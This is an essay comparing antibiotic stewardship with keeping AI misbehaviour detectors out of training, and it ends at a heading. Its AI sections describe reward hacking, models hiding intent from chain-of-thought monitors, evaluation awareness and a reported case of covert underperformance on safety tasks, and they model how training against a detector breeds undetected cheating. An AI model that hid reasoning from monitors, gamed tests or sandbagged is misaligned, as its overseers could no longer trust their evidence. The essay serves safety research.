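# Antibiotic stewardship and keeping some alignment measurement tools out of training

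## Antibiotic resistance and tests that models are trained on

Antibiotic stewardship is a set of rules and advice on which antibiotics doctors prescribe, when and for how long. Hospitals and governments adopted it because every course of an antibiotic favours the bacteria that survive it, and in time their descendants can become so common that the drug stops working. Many schemes therefore reserve a few last-resort antibiotics for infections that the usual drugs no longer cure.

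AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, has a problem that looks similar. Researchers have built tools that detect misbehaviour in a model, such as lying to a user or cheating on a task. If a developer trains a model until one of these tools stops detecting misbehaviour, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may now misbehave in ways the tool misses, and the developer cannot use the tool to find out which. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep certain tools for measurement only. Developers would agree not to use these held-back tools as a training signal, meaning any score or label that changes what a model learns.

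### How an antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria

Resistance is the acquired ability of bacteria to survive and grow at drug concentrations that would normally stop or kill them. *Microecological Interventions against Antibiotic-Induced Dysbiosis and Related Resistome Expansion*, a medical review, reports an estimate that resistance contributes to 4.95 million deaths a year, including 1.27 million directly attributable to resistant microbes.

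Bacteria make errors when they copy their DNA before dividing, so in a large population a few cells will by chance carry a mutation that makes a particular drug less effective. *Antibiotic Resistance in Bacteria* notes that such a mutation can appear before the bacteria have had any contact with the drug. While the drug is absent, the mutants stay rare because resistance usually slows growth (*Occurrence of antibiotics and bacterial resistance genes in wastewater* describes this stage). When a patient takes the antibiotic, susceptible cells die or stop dividing, and the mutants' offspring take over the space.

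Some invented numbers show how fast this can go. Say an infection of a billion bacteria includes ten resistant cells, and the drug kills all the others. Ten cells need about 27 doublings to become a billion again. If nothing else holds them back, and they double once an hour, the infection returns to its old size in little more than a day, and every cell in it is now resistant. (In a real patient the immune system usually does hold them back, which is why most courses of antibiotics end well.)

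Antibiotics exert what biologists call selection pressure, which means they make some bacterial variants more common than others. This effect depends on the dose, because each strain has its own lowest concentration that visibly stops growth. *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics* explains that when the concentration is above this threshold for susceptible bacteria but below it for resistant ones, only the resistant ones multiply.

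Treating one patient with antibiotics can affect other people because resistant bacteria can spread from person to person and can also pass resistance genes to other bacteria. These genes often travel on plasmids, small loops of DNA that move between cells and sometimes between species, so bacteria that have never been exposed to a drug can become resistant to it. *The Case against Antibiotics and for Anti-Virulence Therapeutics* gives the example of vancomycin resistance, which researchers believe arose in *Enterococcus faecalis* and later moved to *Staphylococcus aureus*. Antibiotics taken for an infection also reach harmless bacteria in the gut and mouth. Resistance genes can build up in these bacteria and later move into species that cause disease.

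So a course of antibiotics benefits the patient, while strangers bear part of the harm. Doctors still prescribe antibiotics heavily. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* cites European figures showing that 20 to 50 per cent of hospital inpatients receive antibiotics on a given day, and adds that up to half of all use may be inappropriate.

### How developers train a language model

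A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a huge amount of human writing. This gives the model much of its usefulness, but it also exposes the model to human cheating, bias and overconfidence, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes. Several more rounds of training follow. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (imitation of chosen examples), reinforcement learning and various alignment procedures, and observes that unwanted behaviour can emerge or return at any of these stages.

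In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a scorer gives each attempt a numerical reward. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer, a human rater, or a second model, called a reward model, that predicts what human raters would prefer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the simplest version, each attempt shifts the weights by an amount proportional to r − b, where r is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward for that task. The shift makes the attempt more probable if r is above b and less probable if r is below b.

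The value of r − b doesn't depend on why an attempt scored well. For example, suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing an automatic test and 0 for failing. If 90 out of 100 attempts fail, eight solve the problem and two tamper with the test so that it passes, the average reward is 0.1. All ten passing attempts then have an r − b of 0.9, so tampering becomes more common along with honest solutions. Researchers call this reward hacking. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, from August 2026, describes reinforcement learning as today's most important training method and warns that it could leave future models with a propensity to lie, cheat and steal.

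Penalties use the same mechanism to discourage behaviour. In an experiment on clinical counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added penalties during training as new bad habits appeared. Common habits became much rarer once they were penalised, though the most common ones persisted at low rates to the end. Another habit kept becoming more common until a penalty explicitly covered it. Training on a score therefore changes behaviour, but it can fail to correct whatever the score does not cover.

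### What each kind of tool shows

A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects another model's reasoning, actions or internals for misbehaviour. The misbehaviour it can catch depends on what it is able to inspect.

The easiest material to read is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why it can be informative. First, nearly all leading models are Transformers, which have to pass any sufficiently long sequential reasoning through the written text, so they need the text as working memory on hard tasks. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, although nothing forces them to. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a monitor reading this text found models subverting tests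 in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems.

A model's chain of thought is useful to monitor partly because most reward models score only the final answer. Training therefore shapes the reasoning mainly through whether it leads to a rewarded answer, so the reasoning can show an intention that would lose the model reward if it appeared in the answer. The chain of thought is still an incomplete record, and Korbak and colleagues caution that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

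A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as deception, from a model's activations rather than its text. Activations are the numbers the model computes to produce the next word. To build a probe, researchers typically record activations while a model gives honest and deceptive answers, then train the classifier to tell the two apart. A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only the property it was trained on, and its accuracy depends on how well the examples represent real deception.

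Interpretability research aims more broadly to explain what goes on inside the whole model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes work at Anthropic, the company he runs, that found over 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept) in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers there have also traced circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. Amodei also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so most are still unidentified, and a search that finds no fault is only weak evidence that there is none.

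A held-out evaluation measures only behaviour. Developers keep its items and scores out of training, then check what the model does in situations it has not practised. One weakness of this method is that a model can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can change how it behaves.

Held-out evaluations come from an older practice in machine learning. Researchers split their data into a training set, from which the model learns; a validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model and pick one; and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If its developers hold out some camera angles and lighting, they can check whether it has learned more than the particular photographs, though only for pictures much like those it trained on. Researchers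 need a separate test set because the validation score becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time they choose a version for its validation score, they favour versions that happen to suit those particular items, so the score drifts upwards for reasons unrelated to quality.

That wear is slow compared with what happens when a model is trained to improve its score. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with a man called Bob who is looking for a French speaker. If Bob asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If he instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say a given sentence in French, the first person to see it looks up the sentence and collects the money.

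Bob's poster is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal explains that researchers already work around this problem by limiting the number of reinforcement learning steps against a reward model, because longer training exploits its flaws. On this account, any one reward model is useful for only a limited amount of training.

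### The parallel

The case for holding tools back rests on four premises.

1. A clean reading from a tool is evidence of good behaviour only if misbehaviour would usually have produced a worse reading.
2. When a tool's reading feeds the reward, training makes every kind of behaviour that gets a clean reading more common.
3. Those kinds of behaviour include some misbehaviour that the tool does not register.
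4. Developers will go on needing evidence of misbehaviour, and they cannot build good new tools as fast as training could spoil the old ones.

The first three points imply that training on a tool can make its clean readings weaker evidence. Together with the fourth, they give developers a reason to keep some tools out of training.

Only the third premise can be tested by experiment. OpenAI found that when it penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. A newer case is harder to interpret. Zvi's post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* relays OpenAI's finding that its flagship model completed about 10 per cent of hidden grading items when a coding task was labelled as safety research and about 16 per cent when a matched task was not. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the chain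 of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The post quotes Marcus Williams, who sees the case as an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. He also says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Nothing in the case shows that training against a monitor caused it.

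The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly the field's slow pace. Anthropic began its interpretability work on language models in 2021, and Amodei gives 2027 as the company's target for tools that reliably detect most model problems.

In March 2025 the blogger Zvi argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the technique they use to find out what the model is up to. Amodei reached much the same conclusion by analogy with splitting data, writing that interpretability should serve as the test set for alignment and the ordinary alignment methods as the training set. He added that even consulting interpretability too often during one training run, and changing the training in response, slowly leaks information about the test. Korbak and colleagues, more cautiously, warn that training directly on the chain of thought may spoil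 it, but allow that such training might sometimes improve alignment enough to be worth the loss. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise argues that some measures are better kept in reserve and others better used in training.

The antibiotic comparison has fewer precedents. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) borrows from the World Health Organization's "reserve" list of antibiotics, but he applies the idea to AI models rather than measurement tools. He is concerned with a population of AI agents that adapt to whatever they meet. He suggests keeping some of the most capable models out of wide deployment, so that the models available for monitoring and intervention stay ahead of the agents they may have to control.

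| Antibiotics | AI models |
|---|---|
| Drug | Measurement tool, such as a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor |
| Bacteria | Variants of a model's behaviour |
| Resistance | Misbehaviour that the tool does not detect |
| Prescriber | Developer |
| Course of treatment | Use of the tool's readings as a training signal |
| Last-resort antibiotic | Held-back tool |

The fifth row needs the most care. Any use of an antibiotic selects for resistance, but a developer can read a probe every day without changing the model, provided that nobody acts on the readings. Amodei compares the interpretability tool to an MRI scan and the training method to a drug. In that analogy, a tool takes on the drug's role only when its readings start to shape the model. Keeping a reserve therefore sacrifices less in AI than in medicine, because developers can use a held-back tool all the time, while a last-resort antibiotic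 goes mostly unused.

The kind of selection also differs, because bacterial mutations are random, while a training algorithm uses the reward to compute which way to move the weights. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training one model to the growth of a single organism, and compares evolution to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models people use, copy or ban. Both kinds of pressure matter for a held-back tool, since a developer who never trains on a probe but discards every version of a model that the probe flags is still selecting for versions that it misses.

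The comparison is weakest on how the harm spreads. Resistance genes travel between bacteria and between patients, so a careless prescriber harms strangers. A developer who trains on a probe mainly makes that probe less reliable on its own model. Chassang describes one way the damage could spread, since AI agents can pass strategies to one another through text, code and files, much as bacteria pass plasmids. This is possible but has not been measured. The case for rules that bind every developer depends on such spread more than the case for one developer's restraint does.

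## How well antibiotic stewardship has worked

Hospitals run stewardship programmes to slow resistance, but most studies of these programmes measure whether doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics and whether patients are harmed as a result. The evidence on both points is good, and much of it comes from randomised trials. The evidence on resistance is thinner and harder to interpret, but it matters more for the comparison with AI because only resistance data can show whether restricting a drug keeps it effective.

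### Antibiotic use and harm to patients

The largest body of trial evidence is in Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 review of 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. In 29 of the trials, programmes raised the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's antibiotic policy from 43 to 58 per cent. In 14 trials, they shortened the average course of antibiotics from 11 days to about nine. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, but the main results were similar when the reviewers included only the better ones.

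In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, the death rate was 11 per cent both with and without a stewardship programme. The margin of error is narrow, so any increase in deaths that the trials missed is probably small. Patients went home about a day sooner with a programme. Cochrane judges that more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship are unlikely to change the conclusion.

This result comes largely from cutting unnecessary treatment. So much hospital prescribing is inappropriate that a programme can cut a lot of it without withholding drugs from patients who need them. The trials provide less evidence about the harder case, in which a hospital withholds a drug that would have helped the patient being treated.

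In *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally*, Zay Ya, Win and colleagues (2023) reviewed 52 studies from hospitals and other settings, covering more than 1.7 million patients, and could pool the numbers from 34. The share of patients prescribed an antibiotic fell by 10 percentage points after the programmes were introduced. Consumption, measured in standard daily doses, fell by 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 8 to 44 per cent.

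The 28 per cent fall may overstate the programmes' effect. A statistical test suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The figure also comes from studies that counted particular classes of antibiotic, mostly those the programmes were trying to cut. Doctors who give up one antibiotic may prescribe another, so total consumption is a better measure. Across five further estimates of a facility's total consumption, the fall was 18 per cent, with an interval that included no change.

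Stewardship programmes appeared to reduce prescriptions more in poorer countries (by 30 per cent) than in rich ones (by 6 per cent), but the 30 per cent figure comes from four studies, three from China and one from Iran.

### Restrictive rules and feedback

A hospital can change prescribing by rule or by persuasion. Under a restrictive rule, a doctor may need a specialist's approval before the pharmacy releases a drug. Under what Cochrane calls enablement, the doctor still chooses the drug but gets advice, reminders or feedback. For example, a pharmacist may review recent prescriptions and discuss them with ward staff.

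Cochrane found that restriction and enablement both improved compliance with antibiotic policies, and that restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Feedback probably made enablement more effective, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials of enablement included it. Seven studies raised concerns that restrictive rules delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and ward doctors, problems that advice did not seem to cause. Cochrane rates the evidence for these concerns as low-certainty.

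The results are less clear-cut in a newer review, *Systematic review of implementing stewardship activities to promote appropriate antimicrobial use* (McKay, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026), which classified the effects on antibiotic use and cost in each of 250 studies as beneficial, mixed, null or harmful. About half of the studies that used education or feedback reported only beneficial effects. Of those that used prior approval or other restrictions, 70 per cent reported mixed effects, the highest rate for any strategy. This may be consistent with Cochrane, because a rule that reduces use of the restricted drug but pushes doctors towards another would count as mixed even if everyone followed it. It is also hard to attribute a result to any one strategy, since 83 per cent of the studies used more than one.

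*Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (López-Viñau, Peñalva and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme to reduce the use of carbapenems at a 1,000-bed hospital in Córdoba, Spain. Carbapenems are broad-spectrum antibiotics that doctors often keep for bacteria resistant to other drugs. A doctor who wanted one filled in a form, and the pharmacy dispensed it at once, so patients did not have to wait. A specialist then met the doctor, usually the same day, to discuss the case and alternatives. Specialists held 1,359 of these conversations. Of the 282 doctors who answered a survey, 98 per cent said they were satisfied with the programme.

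### Resistance before and after a programme

The most favourable evidence on resistance comes from Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*. They pooled 32 hospital studies from 20 countries, covering about nine million patient-days. For each kind of resistant bacterium, they divided the rate of new cases after the programme began by the rate before it, so a ratio of 0.49 means a 51 per cent fall. They counted both infections and colonisation, in which a patient carries the bacteria without being ill.

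| Outcome | Ratio, after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria | 0.49 | 0.35–0.68 |
| Gram-negative bacteria with ESBL enzymes | 0.52 | 0.27–0.98 |
| MRSA | 0.63 | 0.45–0.88 |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.68 | 0.53–0.88 |
| Quinolone-resistant Gram-negative bacteria | 0.74 | 0.50–1.11 |
| Aminoglycoside-resistant Gram-negative bacteria | 0.82 | 0.56–1.20 |
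| Vancomycin-resistant enterococci | 1.40 | 0.81–2.43 |

Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, have an extra outer membrane that keeps many drugs out. ESBL enzymes break down most penicillins and cephalosporins. MRSA is *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs. Quinolones and aminoglycosides are two other classes of antibiotic. The last three intervals include 1, so the data do not establish a change in either direction.

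*C. difficile* causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed the gut bacteria that normally keep it in check. A fall in these infections is a benefit of prescribing fewer antibiotics, but it is not evidence that any drug has regained its effectiveness.

Cochrane examined some of the same outcomes and was much less confident. The median change across its studies was a 13 per cent fall in resistant Gram-negative bacteria and a 19 per cent fall in resistant Gram-positive bacteria, the other large group. For both groups, the middle half of the results ranged from a clear fall to a rise of more than 20 per cent. Cochrane rated this evidence very low-certainty and concluded that the results varied too much for a reliable estimate.

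Most of the studies behind these numbers compared a period before the programme with a period after it. This design can exaggerate a programme's effect, because hospitals often start one when things are going badly. Suppose a ward averages five resistant infections a month, and the managers act after a month with twelve. The next few months will probably have fewer than twelve whatever the managers do.

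A second problem is that resistance rates can change for reasons other than stewardship. Lemmen and Lewalter (2018), in *Antibiotic stewardship and horizontal infection control are more effective than screening*, note that MRSA's average share of *S. aureus* samples across the European Union fell from 18.8 per cent in 2012 to 16.8 per cent in 2015. A hospital that began a programme in 2012 might therefore have seen less MRSA by 2015 even without the programme. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a trend.

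An interrupted time series deals with part of this. Researchers measure resistance at many points before the programme, project the trend forward, and compare the projection with later measurements. When Baur and colleagues split their results by study design, the simple before-and-after studies had a pooled ratio of 0.66, a fall of about a third. The six interrupted time series had a ratio of 1.20, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.50.

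That contrast is a reason not to take the headline figures at face value, but it does not show that stewardship fails. Baur and colleagues calculated the same crude ratio for every study design, so a programme that slowed a steep rise in resistance to a gentle one would still have a ratio above 1. Simple before-and-after studies have the same problem whenever resistance is already rising, and can make a useful programme look like a failure.

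Improvements in hand hygiene also make the effect of stewardship harder to measure. Stewardship reduces the advantage that resistant bacteria have inside a patient, while hygiene stops them from spreading to other patients. Baur and colleagues found that resistance fell by 66 per cent where hospitals combined stewardship with better hand hygiene, and by 17 per cent where they did not. The lowest ratio for MRSA in their analysis came from a Thai intensive care unit that introduced prescribing audits along with patient isolation, cleaning, hand hygiene and antiseptic bathing, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from the audits.

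Better hygiene alone can considerably reduce the spread of resistant bacteria. Lemmen and Lewalter describe a campaign at the university hospital in Geneva, where staff compliance with hand hygiene rose from 48 to 66 per cent between 1994 and 1997. MRSA transmission fell by more than half over the same period, from 2.16 to 0.93 cases per 10,000 patient-days. The 17 per cent fall without a hygiene campaign is therefore probably a better guide to the effect of stewardship alone than the larger figures, though even that estimate depends heavily on before-and-after comparisons.

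Many studies have been published since 2017, but they have not removed these doubts. Of the 250 in the review by McKay and colleagues, 91 per cent compared periods before and after the intervention, and 70 per cent took place at a single site. Only 18 per cent tracked the emergence of multidrug-resistant organisms. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* gives a more optimistic account of stewardship for children, citing a review of 113 studies in which all seven that measured resistance reported improvement. Those seven are a small group and may be unrepresentative, since hospitals have more reason to publish good news about resistance.

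### Why some resistance fell and some did not

Individual programmes show more clearly what happens when a hospital restricts a drug. The Córdoba programme had some of the most encouraging results in this literature. In 2012 a patient transferred from Italy brought in a carbapenem-resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which became established in the hospital. The hospital began restricting carbapenems in February 2014. Two years later, carbapenem use was 84 per cent below the level predicted by the earlier trend, and new cases of carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacteria were 80 per cent below their predicted level. Death rates did not change. Compliance with hand hygiene also held steady, which rules out better hygiene, the most obvious alternative explanation for the drop in cases.

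The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. López-Viñau and colleagues had 13 months of data from before the programme, when resistant *Klebsiella* was increasing, and they measured the fall against the level expected if that increase had continued, so part of the 80 per cent is a rise that the hospital may have avoided. For *Klebsiella* alone, they estimated a 91 per cent fall, but the interval around that estimate extends past 100 per cent, which is impossible and suggests that the projected trend is a rough guide. The programme made no detectable difference to two other carbapenem-resistant species, which were already declining before it began. López-Viñau and colleagues also cite another study in which an internal medicine unit cut its carbapenem use but resistant *Klebsiella* infections did not fall.

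Results were more mixed at Soroka University Medical Center in southern Israel, which from 2015 required a specialist's approval for most antibiotics. Ziv-On, Friger and colleagues (2021) found in *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* that total antibiotic use fell by 31 per cent. The table shows how much the use of each drug fell, and what share of *E. coli* from urine samples resisted it before and after the programme began.

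| Antibiotic | Change in use | Resistant before | Resistant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinolones (tested with ciprofloxacin) | −52% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Aminoglycosides (tested with gentamicin) | −32% | 18.7% | 15.4% |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | −58% | 29.6% | 32.6% |

When quinolone use was halved, resistance to quinolones fell by about a tenth. Amoxicillin-clavulanate use was cut the most, but resistance to it rose slightly. Ziv-On and colleagues suggest that this resistance may take longer to fall because the bacteria have several ways to resist drugs of this type, or that cutting use may not be enough without infection control.

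Another possible explanation is that continued cephalosporin use kept bacteria with ESBL enzymes common while doctors were giving up amoxicillin-clavulanate. These enzymes protect bacteria against cephalosporins, and bacteria that carry them often resist other drugs as well. The hospital left several cephalosporins off its restricted list, including cefuroxime, and resistance to cefuroxime rose from 26.3 to 32.8 per cent. Ziv-On and colleagues conclude that stewardship can reduce resistance whichever drugs it targets, as long as total use falls, but their figures for amoxicillin-clavulanate and cefuroxime fit that conclusion badly.

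The study also tracked antibiotic use only inside the hospital, but about half of the samples came from the emergency department, where many patients would have picked up their bacteria at home.

Singapore's government put 20 million Singapore dollars into stewardship teams at public hospitals from 2011. Ng, Ang and colleagues (2023) followed seven of these hospitals until 2020 in *Antibiotic utilisation and resistance over the first decade*. Doctors accepted three quarters of the teams' 87,010 recommendations. In the five hospitals with complete records, use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell from 715 to 510 daily doses per 1,000 inpatient-days. The other two could not report all their quinolones. Across all seven hospitals, use of the remaining broad-spectrum drugs stayed flat.

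Resistant bacteria declined only slightly over the decade, from 11.9 to 11.0 samples per 1,000 inpatient-days. MRSA halved, which accounted for all of the decline. Without MRSA, the rate was 10.1 at both the start and the end, though it rose and fell in between. Resistant *Acinetobacter*, a common cause of infection in intensive care, fell by about four fifths. Ciprofloxacin-resistant *E. coli* rose from 3.3 to 4.3, even though quinolone use had fallen in the early years. Carbapenem-resistant *E. coli* tripled, though from a very low base.

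Ng and colleagues had no data from before 2011 and no hospitals without a programme to compare with, so their figures cannot show what would have happened without stewardship. They do show that a country can run a well-funded programme for ten years, with most doctors cooperating, and still see some kinds of resistance grow.

A trial in Viet Nam, reported in *Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance*, used a stronger design. At each of two provincial hospitals, it compared four wards in a 12-month programme with four wards outside it. The comparison wards should reveal any trend that affects the whole hospital. Antibiotic use dropped immediately in one hospital, by about 96 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, but total use did not change in the other. In both hospitals, *E. coli* became less resistant to aminoglycosides and some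 cephalosporins, while *Pseudomonas* became more resistant to at least one drug. Carbapenem resistance in *Klebsiella* fell in the first hospital and rose in the second. Even with this design, staff and patients can carry bacteria between wards, which would obscure differences between the two groups.

Some of this inconsistency follows from how resistance persists. Without the drug, resistant bacteria lose ground only if resistance slows their growth. If they leave a fraction c fewer descendants per generation than susceptible bacteria do, the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells after n generations is

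R(n) = R(0) × (1 − c)ⁿ.

If resistance reduces bacterial fitness by 1 per cent, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria halves about every 69 generations. If the reduction is 0.1 per cent, halving takes about 690 generations, and if there is no reduction, the ratio never falls. Bacteria can also acquire mutations that restore their growth while leaving them resistant, so the disadvantage can shrink over time.

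Stewardship is also harder when resistance genes spread together. The *Klebsiella* strain in Córdoba resisted fluoroquinolones, two aminoglycosides and co-trimoxazole as well as carbapenems, so treatment with any of those drugs would have favoured it. A hospital that restricts only one of them removes only part of the selection pressure. But López-Viñau and colleagues point out that resistance genes often sit on plasmids, which a bacterium may lose if they are unstable in it and no drug selects for them. That could explain why resistance fell quickly in Córdoba when it barely changed elsewhere.

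People also carry resistant bacteria for a long time and bring them in from outside, so a hospital can halve its own prescriptions and still admit patients who carry them. Up to 80 per cent of German hospital patients with multidrug-resistant bacteria already carried them on arrival. Lemmen and Lewalter cite a German hospital where MRSA carriage had a half-life of 549 days, even after treatment to remove it.

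### When doctors switch to another drug

When a hospital restricts an antibiotic, patients with infections still need treatment, so some prescriptions shift to other available drugs. Researchers call this "squeezing the balloon" because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another part bulge.

This shift occurred in many programmes. A British hospital in the analysis by Baur and colleagues restricted cephalosporins and quinolones, and its use of penicillins and of drugs against *Pseudomonas* rose. In the five Singapore hospitals with full records, use of the cephalosporin ceftriaxone fell by more than 40 per cent, while use of intravenous amoxicillin-clavulanate rose. Doctors in Córdoba replaced only some carbapenems with penicillin-type drugs combined with an inhibitor of the bacteria's defensive enzymes, and the hospital's total antibiotic use was 16 per cent below the predicted level.

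When a programme restricts some antibiotics, resistance can shift to the drugs prescribed instead. Baur and colleagues' analysis includes a Turkish intensive care unit that restricted antibiotics. Resistant *Klebsiella* became less common there, but *Acinetobacter* resistant to amikacin, an aminoglycoside, became more common. A switch to amikacin would explain the increase, though other causes could too. Across the analysis, programmes that focused on a single class of antibiotic had a pooled ratio of 1.28, compared with 0.77 for antibiotic restriction in general. The interval for single-class programmes ran from 0.68 to 2.41, so the difference is suggestive at best.

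Substitution is sometimes the right choice. A hospital may accept more resistance to a drug it has less need to protect in order to preserve carbapenems. To avoid counting the fall in carbapenem use as pure gain, it needs to measure total antibiotic use and resistance to the likely substitutes. Similarly, an AI developer who stops training on one monitor still wants a training signal, and may be tempted to train on another monitor that detects misbehaviour in much the same way.

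### Slowing resistance and reversing it

Stewardship can succeed by slowing the growth of resistance or by reversing it. A hospital can show a reversal by finding fewer resistant bacteria than it once had and ruling out other causes. Slower growth is harder to show because the hospital must estimate how much resistance there would have been without the programme, and few studies have the long records or comparison groups needed to do that.

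Rising resistance has reversed in some places. In Córdoba, carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* had been increasing and then fell steeply, and at Soroka, resistance to quinolones and aminoglycosides began to fall after rising. But the average improvement at Soroka over the four years after the programme began was small. In that period 30 per cent of *E. coli* from urine resisted ciprofloxacin, compared with 34 per cent before. Resistance was still declining when the study ended, so the level by then was probably lower than the average. Over most of those years, though, the change would have been little help to a doctor choosing a drug before the laboratory results arrived.

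The case that stewardship slows resistance rests more on mechanism than on direct measurement. Prescribing fewer courses of antibiotics reduces selection pressure, and the trials show that hospitals can do this safely. That is a sound reason to restrict a drug, and a stronger one while resistance is still rare, because hospitals are then protecting nearly all of the drug's usefulness instead of trying to recover what has been lost.

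An AI developer who has saved an earlier copy of a model can return to it and repeat the later training without the tool's score in the reward. Hospitals cannot similarly restore the bacteria they had before a drug came into heavy use. Damage to a tool is therefore easier to undo than antibiotic resistance, provided that the developer notices the damage and is willing to pay for the training again.

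## What happens to a test once a model is trained on it

A developer can return to an earlier copy of a model only after noticing that training has damaged a tool, and the tool's own readings may not show the damage. A detector can flag the fewest cases when cheating is most common. A small invented example shows how this happens and why it doesn't always.

### Honest work, caught cheating and missed cheating

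Suppose a developer trains a model on one kind of coding task, and the model can do the work honestly, cheat in a way that the detector catches, or cheat in a way that it misses. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, because some honest attempts fail. Cheating always passes the tests, which earns 1.0, but the developer deducts 0.6 whenever the detector catches it. Detected cheating therefore earns 0.4, and undetected cheating earns 1.0. At the start, the model works honestly in 50 per cent of attempts, cheats and gets caught in 49.9 per cent, and cheats undetected in 0.1 per cent.

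Each round of training multiplies a behaviour's weight by e (about 2.718) to the power of its reward, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent. A behaviour with reward r and starting share p(0) has this share after n rounds:

p(n) = p(0) × e^(rn) ÷ Z(n),

where Z(n) is the sum of p(0) × e^(rn) over all three behaviours.

| Round | Honest work | Caught cheating | Missed cheating | Average reward |
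|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 68.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 16.1% | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| 12 | 75.0% | 6.8% | 18.2% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 44.6% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 0.94 |

Over the first eight rounds, training reduces cheating of both kinds from 50 to 20 per cent of attempts, and the detector flags fewer and fewer attempts. Over the next eight rounds, the share of attempts it flags keeps falling, to under 2 per cent, but cheating rises to 55 per cent.

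Roughly, a behaviour gains share only while its reward is above the average, which is the r − b rule from the first section. At first, caught cheating keeps the average below 0.6, the reward for honest work, so honest work gains share. At about round nine, with caught cheating now rare and missed cheating more common, the average passes 0.6 and honest work begins to lose share too.

If the model has no undetected way to cheat, 96 per cent of its attempts are honest after 16 rounds, and the detector fires on the remaining 4 per cent. That is about twice as often as it fires on the model that cheats in most of its attempts, so a developer who chose the model with fewer alarms would choose the one that cheats more.

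The outcome depends on whether the model can reach undetected cheating and whether that cheating gets a higher reward than honest work. If the reward for undetected cheating were 0.5 instead of 1.0, it would dwindle and honest work would prevail. Making undetected cheating rarer at the start gives much weaker protection. It overtakes honest work after ln(500) ÷ 0.4 rounds, or about 16, where 500 is the ratio of their starting shares and 0.4 is the gap between their rewards. If it had started at one attempt in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would have needed about 33 rounds, a delay of 17 rounds for a thousandfold reduction.

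A heavier penalty doesn't help here either. If caught cheating earns −1.0, only 5 per cent of attempts are cheating after eight rounds, which looks much better than 20 per cent, but after 16 rounds the figure is 55 per cent again. The heavier penalty removes caught cheating faster but doesn't change how much more missed cheating earns than honest work.

The multiplication rule simplifies real training, but it has a firm basis. Developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of training with such a penalty: the starting probability of each answer, multiplied by e to the power of its reward divided by the penalty's strength, then rescaled. With a penalty of strength 1/8,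 training would therefore settle at the mixture in the table's row for round 8, however long it ran, and with a strength of 1/16 it would settle at round 16. If the penalty is strong enough, training settles before the turn.

### The same equation in bacteria

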